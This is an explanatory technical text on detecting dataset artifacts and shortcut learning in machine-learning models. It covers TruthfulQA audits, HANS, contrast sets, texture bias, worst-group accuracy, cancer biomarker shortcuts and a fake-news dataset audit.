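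Gardner and colleagues tested data on whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. In "eat spaghetti with forks", for example, the phrase belongs to "eat", but in "eat spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to "spaghetti". The combination of "have" and "of" strongly predicted the answer, but they judged that it was not an artifact because a phrase starting with "of" almost never belongs to "have" in English.

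Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the distinction more precise with two probabilities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else would change an example's correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change its correct label to the one in question. Both are averages over contexts, and estimating them requires editing examples and having people relabel them.

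In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is irrelevant because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label. The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Here the word "not" is necessary, because nobody could tell the label with it blanked out, but it isn't sufficient, because many hypotheses with "not" are true.

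A good model should ignore a film director's name but has to read the word "not". It is fair to test whether a prediction stays the same when an irrelevant feature such as the name changes, but the same test on "not" would penalise a model for noticing the negation. The difference also matters when repairing a dataset. When Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels, models became insensitive to a planted "!!" but remained sensitive to word overlap, which is one of the limits of balancing.

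A necessary feature can still be part of an artifact. For example, negation is overused in SNLI's contradictions. Both objections are to treating every flagged word as a defect. Even if both are right, a word counter could still score 90% on Eisenstein's reviews, and that score would be little evidence that it understands negation. After running a z-test, a researcher can replace each flagged word in a few examples and see whether the correct label changes. If it never does, the word is probably an artifact. If it does, the researcher can check whether the dataset has enough examples where the word appears with the other labels.

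### An audit of truthfulness benchmarks

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, faced this question when they audited the 790 questions in the two-option version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions mentioned earlier. They described every answer with six features, none of which requires understanding it:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
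- its rate of hedges such as "probably"
- its number of words
- its average word length
- how varied its vocabulary is

A logistic regression trained on these features labeled single answers as correct or incorrect without access to the question. Both answers to a question stayed in the same cross-validation fold. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and its AUC was 0.715. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592.

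The audit lists how many answers contain each negation word, so we can apply PMI and the z-test with $p_0 = 0.5$. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy when it stops counting that word as a negation.

| Word | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | PMI with "correct" | z | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 | 0.47 | 9.3 | 63.4% |
| nothing | 61 | 0 | 0.69 | 7.8 | 65.9% |
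| not | 96 | 38 | 0.36 | 5.0 | 66.1% |
| doesn't | 5 | 1 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 68.7% |

PMI ranks "doesn't" above "no", but dropping "doesn't" makes almost no difference to the classifier, while dropping "no" costs it 5.5 percentage points.

Negation is rarely irrelevant here in Joshi and colleagues' sense. The questions are about misconceptions, so the truthful answer is often a denial, and deleting the "not" would make many correct answers false. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this but object that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reward models for favoring denials. The objection is fair, because a model that favors denials would score well here and badly on questions where the surprising claim is true.

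The same six features revealed larger problems in other datasets. On HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise invented answers, the AUC was 0.973, mainly because the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, so it has the same flaw. On SNLI the AUC was only 0.591, even though hypothesis-only classifiers do well on that dataset. The six features are too general to pick up cues such as the word "outdoors", so a low score on this audit is weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

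To repair TruthfulQA, the researchers removed the question-answer pairs that most reinforced the pattern. For pair $i$ and feature $f$, let $\Delta_{if}$ be the standardised difference between the correct and incorrect answer, $D_f$ the average difference over the dataset, and $\beta_f$ the classifier's weight. The pair's score is

$$b_i = \sum_{f:\,\Delta_{if}D_f > 0} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{if}|,$$

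which counts only differences in the same direction as the average. Their program removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then restores any removed pairs that don't push the AUC back above this limit. This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%.

The accuracy is low partly because the program chose pairs that would make it low. Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers. Namjoo and colleagues describe the removals as broad, and every category kept at least one pair, but only 1 of the 10 politics questions and 3 of the 16 nutrition questions remained, compared with 14 of the 16 on misquotations.

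Better evidence comes from 131 new questions whose false answers were longer and contained negations and hedges, while the true answers were plain assertions. The researchers trained nine classifiers on features from language models, once with all of TruthfulQA and once with the pruned set. On the new questions, pruning significantly improved five of the nine. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected by chance. Training on random subsets of the same size gave no such improvement. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers, pruning made no significant difference to any of the nine. So classifiers trained on TruthfulQA learn the cue. The experiment doesn't show how much a language model's own TruthfulQA score depends on it, since the model may never have trained on these answers.

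### What the counts cannot show

Two models trained on the same dataset can rely on different features, so counts from the dataset don't show which features a particular model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten surface patterns in MultiNLI that passed their statistical tests. They then had a language model edit examples to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label, and measured how much a trained classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa.

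The pattern that neither model used was very strongly correlated with its label. When the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", the odds of contradiction were ten times as high as otherwise. A ranking by correlation would have put this pattern well above the single word "never", which had an odds ratio of 2.86.

In film reviews, their tests flagged words with odds ratios averaging about 5, but none of the 13 they could check significantly affected BERT's predictions. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a word like "amazing" would normally be replaced with another word of praise, and BERT evidently responded to both in much the same way. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores such words. It does support Eisenstein's view that words are not artifacts just because they predict the label, though it comes from a single training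 run on each of two review datasets.

A statistical test can also examine only the features someone has listed. In a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. None referred to any of the eight demographic groups annotated in the data, although mentions of such groups are known to cause false alarms in toxicity classifiers. When a language model proposed patterns from unlabelled comments, those that passed the tests covered six of the eight groups but missed "male" and "female".

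## Testing a model with constructed and edited examples

To find out whether a model uses a suspected cue, a tester has to separate the cue from the correct label and see which one the model's answers follow. Researchers have done this by writing new examples, editing existing ones and planting cues of their own. The more of the input they hold fixed, the fewer other explanations remain for a drop in accuracy.

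### Challenge sets

A challenge set consists of test items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, a challenge set for NLI. It targets three shortcuts that all lead a model to answer "entailment" because the hypothesis reuses words from the premise.

| Shortcut | It answers "entailment" when the hypothesis is | An item where it fails | BERT, where the shortcut is right | BERT, where it is wrong |
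|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

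McCoy and colleagues had good reason to suspect these shortcuts. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 of the hypotheses that use only words from their premise are entailments, and 261 are not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle these 133 by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the one about word overlap.

For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five templates where it works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 items from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being implausible. They also used only verbs that appear in MultiNLI's training data at least 50 times in each grammatical pattern the items use.

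BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set but averaged 55% across the six parts of HANS. The breakdown shows that it answered "entailment" almost every time. The average alone looks like random guessing between two labels, so HANS results should include the accuracy on each label.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain why models' errors on HANS fall almost entirely on one label. People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI, with online workers scoring 76% on it, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), and three linguists averaged 97%.

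A more serious objection is that HANS may test models on unfamiliar sentences. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items built from HANS's templates to MultiNLI's 392,702 training items, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. The architecture could evidently tell these sentences apart, but the original training data had not taught it to. BERT could also have memorised the templates, so the researchers retrained it with some of them withheld.

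The added training had mixed results. BERT's accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on sentences that swap subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators"), a template it had not seen. On passive sentences with true hypotheses, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The remaining passive examples in training were all non-entailments, so BERT had probably learned to predict non-entailment for every passive premise. On a separate set of sentences comparing people or animals, accuracy on non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

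Low accuracy on HANS is good evidence that a model will mislabel sentences like those in it, whether or not the model fails because they are unfamiliar. A high score means less if the model has trained on similar items, which is possible because HANS has been public since 2019.

Better pretraining helps to some extent. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI in 2026, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. If RoBERTa gets nearly all the entailment items right, as BERT did in 2019, it gets only about half of the non-entailment items right.

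### A mirrored test set

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found a way to cancel many cues at once without listing them. They studied a test that gives a model a claim, a reason and two statements called warrants, and asks it to pick the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

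BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training. This was surprising, because the items depend on facts about the world that the test doesn't supply. Niven and Kao found that "not" appears in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and that this warrant is correct in 61% of those. Someone who picked it and guessed on the remaining items would score

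$$0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.5 \approx 57\%.$$

The same rule gives only 52% on the test items alone, so "not" can't fully explain BERT's score. But BERT reached 71% in its best run when given only the warrants, so the warrants contain other cues too.

Each wrong warrant in the original test supports the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the other warrant as the correct answer. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so no rule that uses only the warrants can score above 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, had a median score of 50.5% on the expanded test and a best score of 53%.

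Niven and Kao conclude that cues explain all of BERT's performance. Part of their argument is weak because it adds up differences between the best of 20 runs with different parts of the input, even though median accuracy fell from 67.5% to 57.4% when the input included the reason as well as the warrants. The mirrored test is much stronger evidence, because BERT lost its whole advantage over chance when cues in the warrants no longer predicted the answer.

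A model can still score 50% in two ways. A model that ignores the claim gets exactly one item right in each mirrored pair, while a model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Scoring each pair as a unit would distinguish the two. Mirroring also does not remove cues that depend on the combination of claim and warrant, and Niven and Kao report that models trained on mirrored data beat chance by using such cues.

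### Contrast sets

In most tasks, no single change reverses the answer to every item, so people have to edit the items one at a time. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose that a dataset's designers make small edits to items from their own test set so that the correct label changes. One item pairs two photographs with a sentence saying that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false but keeps almost all the other words, including any that a model might be using as a cue.

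A study of ten datasets recommends listing the skills that the task should require, then writing edits that test each of them. Editors shouldn't look at a model's answers while they work, because they would target that model's particular faults. For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took between 17 and 50 hours.

The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. For $m$ sets $S_1, \dots, S_m$,

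$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\prod_{(x,y)\in S_j} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where the indicator is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that never changes its answer after an edit has a consistency of zero, even if it gets half of all the items right.

The table gives results for three datasets with one edit per original item. The last column is the product of the two accuracies, which is the consistency to expect if mistakes on the original and edited versions were unrelated. This assumes the original accuracy holds for the items the researchers edited.

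| Task and model | Original items | Edited items | Consistency | Expected if mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Whether a statement supports a claim, RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 77.4% |
| What a prepositional phrase attaches to, a parser | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 29.8% |

The first two models come close to the expected figure. The parser's consistency is far below it and not far above 10.7%, the lowest its two accuracies allow. The parser was often right on one version and wrong on the other because it gave both the same structure. Gardner and colleagues illustrate this with the phrases "demanded talks with local US commanders" and "demanded talks with great urgency". The parser seems to prefer attaching "with" to one of the two earlier words, whatever follows "with". It scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark.

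Edited items may be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. To check, the researchers answered items that their teammates had edited from four datasets. Their accuracy fell by 3 points or less on three of the datasets, but by 6.8 points on Quoref, a reading test. The model's score on Quoref fell by 15.1 points, and some of that drop is probably due to the edited items being harder.

The model's score fell most on DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers and events in a passage, from 79.9 to 54.2. Some edits added a step of reasoning, which makes a question harder for any reader. Others changed the order of events, and these are more informative because the original questions usually mentioned events in the same order as the passage. The model scored 67.5 on questions with added steps and 47.3 on those with reordered events, as expected if it had relied on the order.

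A high score on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a low one, since nobody can write every possible edit. Some edits also leave a shortcut working. In one film review, the editor replaced a line about gags that fail miserably with praise for hilarious gags and a deep connection with the audience. A program that only counted words of praise would change its answer correctly. A more demanding edit would keep the words of praise and reverse their meaning. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises had this advantage, because they left the hypothesis and all its cues untouched. (Researchers also train models on edited items, as a repair.)

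### Images with conflicting cues

With images, an experimenter can make two cues that normally occur together point to different labels. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures in 16 categories, using only object and texture images that all four of their networks could recognise. A network that called the cat an elephant had therefore identified the same cat correctly in the original photograph.

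They measured shape bias as

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where the two counts are answers that match the object's shape and answers that match its texture. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet), with the widely used ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

A network can do well on ImageNet using texture alone. One restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-five accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on these images, the small-patch network reached only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so the training images account for much of the bias toward texture.

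Shape bias measures a preference, and these pictures have no correct answer, as the experimenters told their human participants. The measure also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A network that names the shape in 81 of 1,000 pictures and the texture in 19 recognises very little, but it has the same shape bias as one that names the shape in 810 and the texture in 190.

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) counters that the pictures seem to contain much more texture than shape. Style transfer covers the background with texture too. When the researchers replaced the background with white and then gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily. It also rose when they enlarged the object, since doubling an object's width doubles the length of its outline but quadruples the area that texture can fill. A figure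 such as 22.1% therefore depends partly on how the pictures were made, and only scores from the same pictures are comparable.

Recent work with different images still finds a gap between networks and people. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used datasets of 120,000 pictures of 3D models, seen from many angles and with substituted textures, and reports that networks rely more on texture than people do. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, describes a September 2026 study in the journal *iScience* in which a team led by Biyu J. He of New York University altered overall shape, internal parts and texture separately. More than 200 networks did worse than people when only the overall shape could identify the object. This design avoids the problem with the ratio because it measures how well a network recognises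 shape without putting shape and texture in conflict.

Voss gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. The article presents the gap as structural rather than a matter of data, but its leading hypothesis is that training on large image collections reinforces a reliance on texture. Finding the same weakness in hundreds of networks doesn't show whether it comes from their training data or their design.

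Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that purely feed-forward convolutional networks will, because of their design, remain biased towards texture however much data they get. The repainted ImageNet is strong evidence against a simple version of this claim, because the same architecture's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% when only the training images changed. But a network can choose shape over texture without perceiving shape well, so Kayyam could still be right that such networks lack something that new data won't supply. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues that the choice between shape and texture is artificial and that better vision systems would combine local texture with the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

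### Attribution maps

All of these tests start with a suspicion about a particular cue. When testers have none, they often begin with an attribution map, which assigns each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. For a linear model, the contribution of input $x_i$ is $w_i x_i$, and the contributions add up to the output. In the two-feature model described earlier, the intended feature and the cue each contributed 1.5 after 100 training steps, so a map would have given the cue half the credit. For a neural network, one common method multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output,

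$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

and another passes the output backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer in turn. Different methods can produce different maps for the same prediction.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. Its maps for horses highlighted a source tag in the corner that many of the horse photographs carried. To test whether the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers edited the images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the image a horse. They also developed a method that groups similar maps automatically, so that a tester can look for unusual groups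 without inspecting every image.

The edits are better evidence than the maps. A map shows where in the image the model got its information, but not which feature it used there. The network that told stars from moons by their position would probably produce a map centred on the star, because those pixels reveal both position and shape. A map centred on a cat would look equally reassuring whether the network had used the cat's outline or its fur. Some cues, such as the differences in sharpness and contrast between sources of COVID-19 scans, have no location. Maps are therefore most useful for finding cues in parts of the image that should be irrelevant.

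### Removing a cue and keeping the label

UNMASK, the method Ravuru and Srivastava used for their MultiNLI results, automates both the search for cues and the editing. The edits resemble those in a contrast set, except that they don't change the correct label, so a good model's answer should stay the same.

1. A language model proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any item. For MultiNLI it proposed 625. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172, and the statistical tests and a final ranking left ten.
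2. For each pattern, the method takes items that contain it but have a different label from the one it predicts. It checks whether the classifier wrongly gives the predicted label more often on these items than when the pattern is absent.
3. GPT-4o edits items to remove the pattern. The program from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
4. The method measures how much the edit changes the classifier's probability for the predicted label. It counts the pattern as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

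Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the program defined overlap. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. All ten patterns passed step 2 for both BERT and RoBERTa, but four failed step 4 for RoBERTa, so the screening alone would have overstated how many cues that model used.

One pattern ("always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis) failed for both models. The experiment therefore didn't establish that the models use this pattern, but it is only weak evidence that they ignore it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation did. That is well past the 3-point threshold, so the pattern appears to have failed only the significance test. It occurs in just 1% of contradictions,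 which leaves few items to edit.

The edits aren't perfectly controlled either. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. When an item contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. The method also finds only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes most differences of topic or style.

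On the online comments labelled for toxicity, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. The classifier clearly uses these words, but that isn't necessarily a fault, since insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic.

### Planting a cue in the training data

An experimenter who controls both the training and test data can decide exactly how a cue relates to the label. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) took comments labelled with four emotions and inserted the word "honestly" into a third of the amused comments, two thirds of the joyful ones, all of the excited ones and none of the neutral ones. They trained BERT on this data and tested it twice, once with the same proportions and once with the proportions reversed.

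| Planted cue | Same proportions | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| Formal or casual style | 89.1% | 30.2% |

With the single word reversed, BERT did worse than random guessing among the four emotions. The result for style is more worrying in practice, because a tester who counted words would find no single word that explained the result.

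Such an experiment shows which cues a model will learn when they are available, but not whether a model trained on someone else's data has learned a particular artifact from it. The training data may also give the model no reason to prefer the intended feature. In another test, Zhou and colleagues combined each review of how a beer feels in the mouth with a review of its aroma that had the same rating. Either review was enough to predict the label, so nothing in the training data identified the right one. BERT's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.5% when the two ratings disagreed, so it still followed the intended review most of the time.

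Zhou and colleagues also tested three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and smaller models trained with methods designed to resist shortcuts sometimes did better, though none resisted every type of cue. The Llama models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models now in use.

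## Testing a model on subgroups and on data from other sources

Constructed and edited examples take work to make, and someone has to decide what to change. Two other tests use existing examples unchanged. A tester can divide an ordinary test set into groups and score the model on each group separately, or score the model on data that other people collected in a different way.

### Worst-group accuracy

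If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the population and the model has accuracy $A_g$ on it, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g.$$

To look for a shortcut, the tester defines a group for each combination of label and cue. If there are two labels and the cue is either present or absent, this gives four groups. A model that relies on the cue does badly on the groups where the cue suggests the wrong label.

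Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the standard example, the Waterbirds dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. The other counts in the table are estimated from these figures. For each group, the last column shows how much average accuracy falls if accuracy on that group alone drops from 100% to 60%.

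| Group | Training images | Share | Loss in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,490 | 72.8% | 29.1 points |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,060 | 22.2% | 8.9 points |
| Landbird on water | about 180 | 3.8% | 1.5 points |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0.5 points |

A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, its errors lowered the average by only half a point, and misclassifying all of these birds would still have left the average at 96.6%. A program that used only the background would average 95% and score zero on two of the four groups. The network scored at least 60% on every group, so it did not rely only on the background, but nobody could have known this from the average alone.

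A worse model can even have higher average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also trained some networks with a much stronger penalty on large weights and others for only one pass through the data.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
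| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

On the CelebA hair-colour task, where the groups combine hair colour with gender, the strong penalty raised the average score by a point but lowered the worst-group score by about three. On Waterbirds, stopping training after one pass lowered the average score by 3.5 points and the worst-group score by 53. This fits the earlier logistic regression example, in which the model relied on the cue first and corrected its errors on the exceptions later.

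Scoring the groups on the training data would not have revealed the problem. The standard networks got at least 99.9% of the training items right in every group, so they had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. BERT showed the same pattern on MultiNLI, where the groups combined the three labels with the presence or absence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis. On new items, it scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

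Published average accuracies on Waterbirds depend on how the groups are weighted. The test set shows each bird type equally often on land and on water, so that the combinations that are rare in training have enough test images to score. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data to get their average of 97.3%. A plain average over the test images would give the rare combinations much more weight and be lower.

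Small groups also make the worst-group score noisy. With 56 test images and an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Taking the minimum also biases the score downward, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually lower than the true worst-group accuracy. If a model were right 90% of the time on each of four groups of 56 images, its worst-group score would average about 86%.

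A low score in one group can have causes other than a shortcut. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the Waterbirds training set, so a network might do worse on waterbirds whatever the background. The fairer comparison is between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. In natural photographs, where nobody chose the backgrounds, rare combinations of object and background may also be harder to recognise or more often mislabelled.

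The test also requires the tester to know the groups. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, argue that this is often unrealistic in medicine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the groups that mattered changed with new variants, vaccination and treatment. A broad label, such as a disease name, can also hide a rare subtype on which the model fails. Where groups are known, the gap between average and worst-group performance varies by dataset. An ordinary network averaged 95.1% on a registry of heart patients and scored 93.3% in its worst group, compared with 80.0% and 72.1% on intensive-care records. These groups were demographic, so the gaps show unequal performance but don't identify a cue the model relied on.

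### Cancer biomarkers within strata

A tester can also define groups by a cue alone, keeping only cases that share one value of the cue (a stratum) and checking whether the model can still tell the labels apart. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick did this in a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, using networks that predict biomarkers from microscope images of tumours. The biomarkers were molecular properties, such as gene mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally test for these directly, but predicting them from images would be faster and cheaper.

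The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) describes a study of 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Biomarkers often occur together. Mutations in the BRAF gene, for instance, are common in colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a pattern of errors in repeated stretches of DNA. A network can therefore predict BRAF mutations by detecting signs of MSI in the tissue.

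Invented figures show why this would look like success. Suppose that 70% of tumours with the mutation have MSI, and 10% of tumours without it do. By the formula used earlier for the hospital rule, a network that detects only MSI has an AUC of $(0.7+0.9)/2 = 0.80$ for the mutation. Among tumours with MSI, its AUC is 0.5, because it cannot rank them.

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) reports that accuracy fell substantially when researchers tested models within strata such as high-grade breast cancers or MSI-positive tumours. Networks that predicted MSI also did worse within strata defined by related molecular features. The researchers, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*, warn that a model with a high overall AUC can still be of no clinical use if it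 confuses MSI with a BRAF mutation, because the two call for different treatments.

They also compared the networks with a simple baseline, the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assign according to how abnormal the tissue looks. For certain biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80%, while grade alone gave about 75%. Like a hypothesis-only score, the 75% doesn't show that the networks relied on grade, but the tests within strata make it more likely that they partly did.

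A model's performance can fall within strata even when it isn't using a shortcut. If a mutation makes tumours grow more abnormally, a high grade is one of its effects, and comparing only high-grade tumours removes some of the signal that a good model should use. This is less of a problem when stratifying by MSI to test a model that predicts BRAF, because doctors need to know about the two separately. The university calls the falls substantial but doesn't give their size, so the comparison with grade is more informative for deciding whether such a network is worth using.

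### An audit of a fake-news dataset

Testing within one dataset can't reveal a cue that every group shares. In the X-ray studies described earlier, testing on scans from another hospital exposed such cues. Verma (2026) applied the same idea to text in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, running a series of tests on a popular fake-news dataset. The paper is a September 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, but it includes code for repeating the analysis.

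The ISOT dataset contains 21,417 real articles from the Reuters news agency and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers often score above 98% on it. Since the two classes come from different publishers, a classifier could reach such a score by recognising Reuters articles.

Verma reports most results as F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of articles labelled fake that really are fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier catches. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

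$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The best of four simple classifiers, which weighted individual words and word pairs, caught 3,536 of 3,580 fake articles in a random test split and wrongly flagged 24 real ones. Its precision was 0.993, its recall 0.988 and its F1 0.991. When Verma shuffled the labels, a classifier's AUC fell to 0.497, so the high scores did not come from a fault in the code.

**Removing the obvious leaks.** Each article has a subject field, such as "worldnews" or "left-news", and no subject appears in both classes. A classifier given only this field had an F1 of 1.000. A logistic regression given the text instead scored 0.9935. Verma then removed duplicate articles, because 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. He also deleted the name "Reuters", which appeared in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. F1 fell only to 0.9814. In the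 preprint's summary, Verma attributes this drop to removing three leaks, but the model that scored 0.9935 did not use the subject field, so the drop comes from removing only the other two.

The words weighted most heavily towards "real" included "said" and the days of the week, which are typical of agency reports. Those weighted most heavily towards "fake" included "video", "featured" and "getty" (from picture credits), which are typical of web pages. Deleting the 100 most heavily weighted words lowered F1 to 0.960, and deleting 1,000 lowered it to 0.926. A classifier trained on 543 articles reached 0.933. The publishers' styles differ in so many words that no list of banned words would remove the difference.

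Verma next trained classifiers on articles about some subjects and tested them on articles about others. The real articles covered American politics in training and world news in testing, and the fake articles also came from different sections. Separately, he trained classifiers on older articles and tested them on newer ones. The table compares the best simple classifier with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million parameters.

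| Test articles | Share fake | Simple classifier, F1 | Simple classifier, AUC | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1% | 0.991 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Newer articles | 11.3% | 0.977 | 0.9993 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Different subjects | 11.9% | 0.807 | 0.987 | 0.259 | 0.965 |

Newer articles caused little trouble, probably because the publishers had kept their house styles. Different subjects caused a large drop, but the share of fake articles also changed, and F1 depends on that share. If a share $\pi$ of the articles is fake and the classifier wrongly flags a share $q$ of the real ones, then

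$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)q}.$$

When fake articles are rarer, the classifier has more real ones to flag by mistake, so precision falls even if $R$ and $q$ stay the same. To correct for this, Verma discarded real articles at random until 46.1% of the test set was fake again, which raised the simple classifier's F1 from 0.807 to 0.943. He concluded that most of the drop came from the changed share of fake articles and a badly placed threshold (the score above which the classifier calls an article fake).

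However, the changed share of fake articles does little damage to F1 by itself. With the simple classifier's original error rates, the formula gives an F1 of 0.973 at the new share, and the test on newer articles, which had almost the same share, gave 0.977. The changed share mattered here because the classifier also wrongly flagged 5.5% of real articles when the subjects changed, up from 0.6% in the random split.

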